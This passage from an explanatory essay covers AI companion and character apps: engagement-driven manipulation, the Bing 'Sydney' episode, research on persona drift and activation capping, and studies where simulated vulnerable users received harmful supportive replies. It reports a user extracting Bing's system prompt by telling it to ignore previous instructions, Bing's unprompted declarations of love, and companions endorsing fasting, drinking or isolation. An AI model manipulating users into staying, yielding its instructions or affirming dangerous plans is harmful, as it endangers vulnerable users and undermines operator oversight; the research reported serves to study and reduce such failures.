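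The audit also doesn't show that any company planned these replies. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition that counts a design as a "dark pattern" if it benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the intention. Chai's method could produce such replies by accident. If Bram answers a goodbye with "Enjoy the bread," the user leaves and the reply counts as bad. If he says there's one thing he never told her about rye, she probably writes back, and a reward model trained on many such cases would learn to score the hint higher. But the audit doesn't show this happening at Chai, which had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that had any.

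Characters can also discourage people from leaving well before a goodbye. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported companions that ended every turn with a question. When one man said he felt better, which might have been a natural place to stop, his companion asked him to describe the feeling. Such questions may lengthen a conversation without making users more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues counted asking about a user's preferences as a form of initiative, and found that initiative didn't predict retention.

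### The operators' case

Operators have reasons to measure engagement. A character made for entertainment has no correct answers to check, and comparing its replies with a reference text would penalise original ones. Irvine and colleagues add that human ratings are expensive and subjective. The time people choose to spend talking to a character is evidence from the users themselves, gathered during ordinary use.

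*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, Meta's two measures of use. Over the whole project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Engagement rose while the characters followed their creators' instructions more closely, which suggests that operators can raise engagement without relying on tricks. It doesn't show that following instructions more closely caused the rise, because Meta changed many things at once.

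Meta also relied less on raw behaviour than Chai had. It found user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, so trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to help pick training examples. It limited any one character to 3% of the conversations it selected for training, and it left out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to score long replies higher. These precautions address noise and the influence of very popular characters but not compulsive use, because Meta still judged success by engagement, and a seven-day test can't show whether people are glad of the time they spent.

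The case for choosing characters by how long users keep talking is strongest when operators compare two versions of a storytelling character over a month or more and count everyone who started. It is much weaker for a companion whose users are lonely, and weakest when a user has just said she wants to go.

### Chai and its rivals in 2026

Chai still advertises "the most engaging social AI". In a July press release, Chai (2026) reported yearly revenue of more than $100 million with a staff of about 15, and said the app was in Apple's review process. The company now also promises to protect users' long-term wellbeing, but the release includes no measure of wellbeing.

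Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained more detail by sending formal questions to four companies. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai still used a mixture of its own and other companies' models in the third quarter of 2025. The company tracked how often conversations turned to prohibited topics and counted pornographic replies in a "family friendly score". Both measures cover what a character says, but neither would flag a polite request to stay for one more thing. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety and no robust way to check users' ages. It stopped offering free access in Australia on 8 March 2026 and announced plans the next day to verify ages through Apple and Google.

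Character.AI told eSafety that it notified users under 18 after an hour on the service. In early 2026 it closed its chats to Australians under 18. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in June that smaller apps have been gaining its former users. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that a company looking only for money would "drop all guardrails".

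Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). Company documents reportedly put average use of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart at more than 70 minutes a day (IANS, *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns*, 2026). Journalists collected parents' accounts of sexual and abusive conversations between Talkie's characters and children, and time spent in those conversations would have counted towards that average. Apple then removed the app worldwide that November.

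## 2023–2026: Characters that change during long conversations

The chat character in Microsoft's redesigned search engine, Bing, went wrong in long conversations. Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing, which could chat as well as search, on 7 February 2023. After about a month, the preview had more than a million users, according to Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* (2023).

Within days of Bing Chat's launch, a student named Kevin Liu told it to ignore its previous instructions, and it printed its system prompt. The prompt gave its codename as Sydney, which Microsoft had not announced but later confirmed. Other users posted hostile replies they had received from Bing. In one exchange, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the person correcting it that they had not been a good user.

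Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published the best-known conversation, which had lasted about two hours, on 16 February. Roose asked about the codename and the rules, then asked what Bing's "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. Bing wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. Later it said that it was Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, Bing told him that he wasn't, and it kept returning to the subject after he tried to change it. Near the end he asked for help buying a garden rake, and Bing gave sensible advice before returning to its love for him.

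Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its account of the first week, that 71% of users had given Bing's answers a thumbs-up. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or out of line with its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It said most people wouldn't run into the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

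The 71% rating is consistent with the hostile replies. It covers answers in general, most of them presumably short, and comes only from people who pressed a button to rate them. Microsoft found that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a million chats would include about 10,000 long ones, and a newspaper could fill a page with just one of them.

On 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question and its reply. In a post with the same heading as the first, Microsoft explained that most people found what they wanted within five turns, and that Bing would clear the conversation after each session to keep the model from getting confused.

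Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), and later to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Microsoft had first reported trouble at 15 turns. But it had also been changing the model and had added a choice of "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones, so the record doesn't show how much the short sessions had helped.

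### Drift and requested roles

Roose asked for a shadow self, so the first dark answers were part of a role he had requested. But the declarations of love look like character drift, because he didn't ask for them and couldn't stop them by changing the subject.

*The Assistant Axis* separates users who demand a bad role in a single message, users who escalate slowly, and conversations that go wrong because of their content. In one example of the first kind, a user told the open model Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of insider information, and it immediately took the role and gave unethical advice. But the model gradually left the role as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and when the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. An operator who looked only at how far the replies strayed from the model's usual personality would have flagged both this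 user and someone who had asked the model to talk like a pirate for ten minutes. The operator also needs to check the transcript to see whether the user asked for the role and whether the character drops it on request.

### How researchers measure drift

One way to measure how a character changes is to ask it the same question at different points in a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". To test that prompt, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a neutral question about what tourists do in London, and used a short program to estimate whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, copies of Llama 2 70B gradually stopped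 following their prompts. *SPASM* (2026) describes a similar test for personalities. Before each turn, the software asks the model fixed questions in a separate call, so that they don't affect the conversation, and measures how far the answers have moved from those at the start.

Direct questions can miss drift, though, because a character may still describe itself correctly when asked but no longer behave that way. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) therefore also had another model rate how well each reply fitted the character's knowledge and style. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary tasks, such as planning four days in Lyon.

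The models lost their characters in both, but faster when doing tasks. Their answers to personality tests moved away from the character and towards those of the same model with no character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Larger models drifted less. Each dialogue was short enough for its model to read in full, so the model still had its instructions.

A third method looks inside the model. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They averaged the activations for each role, and separately for the model's normal answers. The axis is the direction from the average role to the normal assistant:

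v = (average for the assistant) − (average for the roles).

The software places a new reply by calculating how far the reply's activations lie along v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for the assistant and (1, 1) for the roles. The averages differ only in the first number, so the axis would run along that number. A reply at (2, 5) would be at position 2, closer to the roles at 1 than to the assistant at 4.

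When the researchers pushed models away from the assistant end of the axis, the models also became more likely to take on other identities. Qwen, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally named the company that had developed it, but with the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The work extends *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which finds a separate direction for each of several traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An operator can then monitor one trait during a conversation, or push against it. This is more specific than the assistant axis, on which an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. (Chen and colleagues also used the directions to detect changes caused by retraining, which are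 not drift.)

*Assistant Axis* tested which conversations cause drift by having other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In three case studies, the drifted models encouraged delusions or isolation in simulated users.

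Characters can drift in different directions. A plain assistant can move away from its default behavior in an intimate conversation, while a chatbot playing a vampire gradually returns to that default over an afternoon of planning holidays. This return can make a character safer, as the fictional characters refused more harmful requests when they drifted back toward the default.

### Fading instructions

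The oldest of the three main explanations is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. For every word it writes, a model gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a 100-word prompt would get 25% of the attention in a 400-word conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-word one. Li and colleagues measured the prompt's share in a small Llama model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas equal weights would produce a smooth decline.

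That shows only that attention and obedience fall together, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments that raise attention artificially are better evidence of cause. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a very small model given extra attention to the instruction "answer only in French" wrote 94% of its long texts entirely in French, up from 31%. A somewhat larger model kept to French for the whole of an eight-turn conversation 84% to 88% of the time, up from 78%, but that difference could be due to chance.

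A character can fail when its instructions disappear altogether. In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to treat Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach its user on the chat service Discord. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the failure to a software fault. The program sent Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the model still received the earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the automated "heartbeat" messages that checked on the agent, but 46 tests, including a replay of the incident, produced no failures when the personality was in the system prompt on every turn.

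When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of the 20 that received the character description every time. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. Restoring the description fixed all ten sessions in which he tried it. To a user, this would look the same as drift, though strictly it wasn't, because the instructions had changed. The experiment also shows that recent conversation matters. None of 20 sessions treated Paul as a stranger if their last exchange before losing the description was a conversation with a person that was full of Paul's personality.

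### Imitation

Microsoft's remark about tone points to a different cause. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured imitation in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For any type of word, the score is

P(reply contains it, given that the message did) − P(reply contains it).

Suppose 30% of ChatGPT's replies contain a negation such as "not". The score for negations in English was 0.213, so after a user's message with a negation, the figure would be about 51%. Users copied ChatGPT's negations much less, at 0.081. Across all the small grammatical words that Blevins counted, ChatGPT copied users about twice as much as they copied it, and for common nouns about three times as much. (It is hard to answer a question about bread without the word "bread", so the nouns may say more about subject than style.)

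Imitation did not grow consistently over the conversation, so it doesn't by itself explain why a character gets worse after fifteen turns. It could still explain the decline if the user becomes angrier or more intimate with each message and the character keeps matching them. An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), found that models with assistant training generally copied less than models without it. None of these measures covers hostility or affection directly.

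Li and colleagues found that when two copies of a model talked to each other, on average they gradually followed their own instructions less and their partner's more. For example, when a copy told to speak French talked to one told to be joyful, the researchers could test the first for joy as well as for French. Neither copy could see its partner's system prompt, so it could have picked up the partner's instructions only from what the partner wrote.

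### Another learned role

The remaining explanation is that the model moves into a different character it learned in training. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' fictional characters ended up close to the default assistant. So did Paul, who typically became "Claude" when the description was missing. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated each other for 20 turns, and each of the seven models settled into a recognisable style of its own. This also happened when the copies had no assigned sides, and again when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

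When different models debated, they drew each other away from these styles. On a scale from 0 (a model ends where it would with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ends where its partner would), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude's partners began commenting on the conversation, as Claude does. The models also changed a lot in ways unrelated to their partners, so imitation explains only part of the change.

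The conversations in *The Assistant Axis* are the clearest evidence that fading instructions don't fully explain drift. The models had no system prompt to fade, yet they drifted in emotional conversations, though not in coding sessions. Imitation is harder to rule out. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. That would fit a model responding to the user's tone, but it would also fit a learned role that certain messages bring out.

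Roose's question about a rake is a small test of this. It brought Bing back to acting as a search assistant, but Bing then returned to the subject of love without any encouragement, so the earlier conversation must have mattered too. Nobody has published measurements from inside Bing Chat that could show which cause was responsible. The name Sydney doesn't help settle this, because it came from Bing's own instructions.

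### What the remedies cost

Short sessions work against all three causes of drift, because drift develops over long conversations. They also cost almost nothing to run, but they frustrate people who want to talk for longer. A five-turn limit that suits a search engine would make a tutor or a companion almost useless.

Operators can instead repeat the instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. When the instructions were not repeated, the student became steadily more attentive, which did not fit the role.

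| What the model received | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviour, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

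The last column compares the rate of decline once the corrections could take effect. Waiting for drift before correcting it had no clear advantage over correcting on a fixed schedule. A new instruction of two to four sentences about whatever the student was currently doing too much or too little helped most. The model saw each instruction for only one reply, and scores tended to fall again between instructions.

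The specific corrections need constant monitoring. In each conversation, the student wrote 14 replies and the raters made 28 assessments, which adds two model calls per reply, not counting the model that wrote the corrections. The raters agreed so closely that an operator could probably use just one, which would reduce the assessments to 14.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports more encouraging results from rewriting and customer-service tasks, where drift levelled off by itself and reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered that level. The students in Leins and colleagues' study were still drifting at turn 28. The researchers suggest that a person with a task keeps mentioning the goal, which reminds the model how it is supposed to behave, while a friend chatting about school doesn't.

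Users sometimes try to correct a character, as Paul's users did when they pointed out that they were talking on Discord. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, the same remark restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. But in a larger follow-up, when he asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom he was talking to, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. Operators therefore need to check what the software sends to the model, because a transcript can look friendly even when the fault remains.

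Operators who run their own model can intervene inside it, for example by increasing its attention to the instructions, but this can make the model write about those instructions. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports one test in which the share of texts that discussed the instructions in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of this was filler after a story had ended.

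*The Assistant Axis* proposes activation capping, which acts only when a reply strays too far. With h for the activations, v for the axis (scaled to length one) and τ for the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis. If τ is 3 and a reply is at 5, nothing happens. If it is at 1, the software adds 2v and moves it back to 3. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that demanded a bad role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

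They chose those settings after trying many on the same kinds of test, so the figure may somewhat overstate the benefit. It also measures how well the models resist roles they are asked to play. The evidence on unrequested drift comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models answered more carefully and pointed isolated users towards other people. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't access its activations.

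Capping also keeps a model close to the default assistant, which would have suited Bing. But Bram, the teasing baker, is meant to differ from that default, and his usual problem would be drifting back to it. His operator would need to build an axis from Bram's own replies and set a limit that stops him from becoming too much like an assistant.

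## 2023–2026: Attachment, harm to vulnerable users and the loss of a character

A character can do harm without drifting. In harm by agreement, it stays in role and supports a dangerous belief or plan. Suppose an operator builds a companion to be loving and supportive, and a user tells it that she has decided to eat nothing tomorrow. The reply that best fits the character is to support her decision.

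In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) measured how often this happens on Replika, a companion app that the company Luka has run since 2017. They had a language model pose as vulnerable users, so no real person was at risk.

The researchers used nine personas. Eight had a mental health condition, with one man and one woman each for depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a man from an online community that blames women for its members' lack of a partner. Three language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable ones. The researchers tried seven models and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the personas, partly because it rarely interrupted the role-play with a safety warning. It filled in standard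 psychological questionnaires in role, and all eight personas with a condition scored above the usual clinical cut-offs.

Each persona began with about 40 exchanges of small talk, since a companion may treat a new account differently from an old one. It then went through nine scenarios, four for its own group and five shared by all personas. Before Replika received each message, a checking program scored it from 0 to 1 on whether it sounded like the persona, kept to the scenario and followed from the last few turns. If a message scored below 0.8, as about a quarter did, the program gave the simulator advice and had it try again, up to twice.

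GPT-5 then labelled Replika's replies. A reply counted as harmful if it encouraged or normalised something risky, reinforced a harmful belief or undermined the user's safety. The label depended on the message before the reply, because "that's completely understandable" is kind after a bad day at work but dangerous after someone describes hurting themselves. The researchers labelled 250 exchanges by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 86.8%.

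### What the companions replied

Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful. (Their figures for the five groups of personas imply 14.2%.) The total includes the small talk, and in the scenarios alone the rate works out at about 18%. It varied a great deal between scenarios:

| Simulated user | What the user does | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | Feels judged for not eating | 62.5% |
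| Eating disorder | Vows to skip meals and asks for support | 56.2% |
| PTSD | Drinks every night to cope with flashbacks | 56.2% |
| Depression | Prefers to be alone and wants reassurance | 46.9% |
| Depression | Feels hopeless and wonders if anyone would miss them | 6.2% |
| Depression | Thinks others would be better off without them | 0% |
| Anxiety | Panics over a small mistake | 0% |
| Incel | Imagines violent revenge | 31.2% |
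| All nine | Brings a knife into sexual role-play | 48.6% |

Replika responded well to messages that sounded like a crisis but badly to those that sounded like willpower or devotion. It told a persona who planned a day without food that it would support her "no matter what", and told a withdrawn persona, "You don't need anyone else." Luka may have prepared Replika for messages that hint at suicide, which are easier to recognise than a fast that the user calls discipline, but the study can't confirm this.

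The percentages are consistent with 32 replies each for most of the condition-specific scenarios, all from two conversations. Replies within a conversation aren't independent, since a companion that has promised to support a fast will probably keep supporting it. A difference between two rows of the table may therefore mean little. The contrast between whole groups of scenarios is more convincing. Replika gave harmful replies in all four eating-disorder scenarios, at rates from 43.8% to 62.5%, and in none of the four anxiety scenarios.

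About 91% of Replika's replies supported the user or mirrored what the user had said. Only 79 replies changed the subject or set a limit, and GPT-5 labelled one of those 79 harmful.

Juneja and Lomidze then repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. They used two popular, neutral characters called "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend" and avoided ones such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", so the figure describes only the two characters they tested.

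Agreement with harmful beliefs seems to explain much of the gap between the apps. When a persona expressed a harmful belief, 34.6% of Character.AI's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's. But when a persona announced a dangerous plan, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, compared with 60.3% of Character.AI's.

### What simulated users cannot show

These rates describe what happens once a conversation has reached a dangerous subject. The rate in public use also depends on how often that happens:

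harmful share of all replies = Σ (share of exchanges of type s) × (harmful share of replies to type s).

The simulation estimates only the second factor. Suppose 2% of a companion's exchanges resemble the test, 35.7% of its replies in those exchanges are harmful, and no other replies are. Then 0.7% of all its replies are harmful, or about 71,000 in every ten million. If only 0.1% of exchanges resemble the test, the number drops to about 3,600. Only the operator could estimate that share, using its own chat logs.

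The simulated user also can't respond to help the way a real person might. If Replika had talked a persona out of a fast and she had begun chatting about her sister, the checking program would have marked her message down for leaving the scenario and steered her back to the subject. This helps find bad replies, but a real person might calm down, change her mind or close the app. No one knows how a harmful reply affects the person who reads it, either. Some people would ignore it, and for others it might matter more after a year of daily chats than after 40 exchanges of small talk.

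Each reply is labeled either harmful or not harmful, so a slightly too sympathetic remark counts as much as an offer to help someone hide her drinking. The knife scenario accounts for about three in ten of Replika's harmful replies, and people will disagree about how dangerous violent fiction between an adult and a chatbot is.

The method lets an operator rerun the same conversations after every update. Juneja and Lomidze also suggest using the harm labels in training, either as examples of what to avoid or as part of the reward. As with BlenderBot, the training data would need to include harmless conversations, or the companion might start changing the subject in those too.

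### Why companions agree

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers possible causes as hypotheses for others to test. Some of its examples come from science fiction.

One cause is that companions give users what they want in the moment. Knox and colleagues use the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. Similarly, a companion that only follows requests will help the persona who asked for help with her fast. Another cause is what Knox and colleagues call unconditional amiability. A character as steadily affectionate as XiaoIce can correct a user's facts but never show that anything the user does is unwelcome. Juneja and Lomidze likewise found that Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity or care and almost never disapproval. Training text full of jealous lovers may explain why some companions also discourage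 users from seeing other people. Operators who train for engagement or retention could strengthen all these tendencies, and short development cycles leave them little time to see how a relationship goes after a year.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion could leave a lonely man better off than he would be with none and still be harmful because it told him to stop seeing his friends, which a better version would not have done.

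They also describe users burdened by their own kindness. A Replika user wrote on Reddit that he cared what happened to his companion and had realised that her existence depended on his talking to her. He didn't know how to make sure she would be all right if he died or had to stop. The companion had told him she would be alone. A test like Juneja and Lomidze's would probably score such a conversation as harmless, because nothing in it would look like a dangerous plan.

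### What users report

Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, looked for patterns in what people write about their AI partners. They started with 1.38 million posts made in 60 Reddit communities between March 2017 and August 2025. They used a program to keep only the posts in which the writer described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI in the first person, then sorted the remaining 3,400 or so by subject.

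Over the years, a smaller share of the posts dealt with intimacy and a larger share with platform rules, technical faults and effects on the rest of the writer's life. The relationships may have got worse, the operators may have interfered with them more, or contented users may have already said what they wanted. The program's search method may also have skewed the sample, because the researchers built its search patterns from posts with phrases like "deleted my Replika" or "bug ruined our chats", along with posts about falling in love or just starting out.

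Earlier studies that Chang and colleagues review found both benefits and complaints. One linked attachment to AI with loneliness and anxiety about relationships, but also with more positive feelings and a sense of support. These findings don't show that companions make people less lonely, and the 21-day trial of daily companion chats found no overall effect on loneliness. In app reviews, users complained of unwanted sexual messages and of companions that ignored the limits they set. This is the opposite of harm by agreement, because the companion continues with something the user has refused. Making a companion less agreeable in general could make these complaints more common.

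### Meta's written permission

A chatbot may also go along with users because company policy allows it. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that these rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

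The document shows what Meta's staff were allowed to accept when they built and trained the chatbots, but not how often a chatbot behaved this way with a child. Still, an annotator who followed those rules would have passed such a reply, and any model trained on the annotator's judgements would have learned that it was acceptable. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

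### Character.AI before its bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and thought its users should decide what the service was for. Users wrote the characters, which included therapists, physicians, bullies and possessive boyfriends.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February at the age of 14. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, summarises her claim that the platform abused him sexually and emotionally, leading to his death. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes later lawsuits by other parents who said that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

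The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters said. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of Garcia's claims go forward. In early 2026 Character.AI settled the lawsuits for an undisclosed amount, so no court has found that a character caused or contributed to a death. Such a finding would have been hard to reach, because suicide seldom has a single cause and no one can tell from a chat log what would have happened if the boy had never used the character.

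The lawsuits and public pressure changed the service well before any trial. In 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' measures. In 2026 Character.AI increased its monitoring of conversations and added support for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

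Laws in New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require some of this. Both oblige operators of AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at intervals that they are talking to software. In California, operators must give users they know to be minors this reminder at least every three hours, and suggest that they take a break. These duties apply whatever the character's personality, so every companion character must sometimes step out of role.

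### Who gets the chats

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a US court supervises a company while it deals with its debts and perhaps sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It hoped a buyer would keep the platform running and said it would otherwise close the platform. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

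The assets the company could sell included its users' conversations. The company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Within days, a coalition of 40 attorneys general nonetheless asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

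The dispute was partly about that privacy policy. Under American bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to pass personal information to outsiders can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the promise or the court hears from an independent privacy ombudsman before approving it. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that in October the Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. all wanted an ombudsman, and that Character.AI replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, and on 4 November the court approved rules for the bidding. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the formal notice.

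Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app and its data, at $10 million. The LLC was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the starting point for the auction. The company wanted to keep the backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

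On 23 November 42 attorneys general filed a longer objection. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their allegations:

- The sale would cover the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with users' internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to people it flagged.
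- Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data again.
- The policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".
- The service itself appeared to break state laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

These are one side's claims, and the court has not ruled on them.

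Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with an offer worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bought a separate, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million, without the app or the chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. Some press reports still said that the sale included minors' chats. The judge had yet to approve the deal, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

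Excluding minors from the sale answers one of the most serious objections, but only as far as the company knows its users' ages, and some children will have given false ones. Based on the company's description of the terms, the sale also seems to include the account of someone who joined at 15 and is now 19, with the conversations they had as a child.

The company's point about continuity still has merit. A user's chat history is a private record, but it is also much of what makes the companion hers. If the court excluded every conversation from the sale, it would protect people who dread a stranger reading them, but the character would no longer remember users who had talked to it for three years. One compromise would be to transfer a history only after the user has logged in and agreed. The buyer would then lose the records of people who had stopped using the service, who are the least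 likely to have heard about the sale.

Even users who keep everything may find that their character changes. The cash part of the winning bid would cover about three months of Character.AI's losses at their previous rate, so the new owner will probably have to charge more or spend less. Switching to a cheaper model would change how every character talks.

### When a companion changes overnight

Replika's users had already been through such a change in February 2023, when its developer, Luka, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. Companions that had been affectionate the week before now avoided erotic conversation, and many users wrote that their partner had turned cold or been replaced. Moderators of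 the main Replika forum posted details of suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before 1 February.

De Freitas and colleagues published a study of this update in 2024. They found that many users believed their companion was no longer the same character. Users who believed this tended to mourn the companion and think less of the new version. The app, the name and the face had not changed, which suggests that people grieve for a pattern of behaviour as well as for a product. In further experiments, users expected to mourn a companion more than other products they owned. Chang and colleagues cite other research that also found romances with Replika highly sensitive to new models and new moderation rules.

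People became attached to artificial companions before there were language models. Knox and colleagues mention the Japanese owners who held mourning ceremonies for Sony's robot dogs when repairs ended, and the players who protested in 2013 when Electronic Arts closed a game in which they kept virtual pets. Characters built on language models seem to know more about their users than those robot dogs and virtual pets did.

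OpenAI twice withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many people knew as ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users complained about lost work habits, and Knox and colleagues note that others mourned. OpenAI restored the model to paying subscribers about a day later. Chang and colleagues' collection of posts ends on 12 August, so it includes very little of this reaction. OpenAI withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and they were probably the most attached, because by then they had to pay for the model and pick it from a menu.

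### Whether to remove a harmful character

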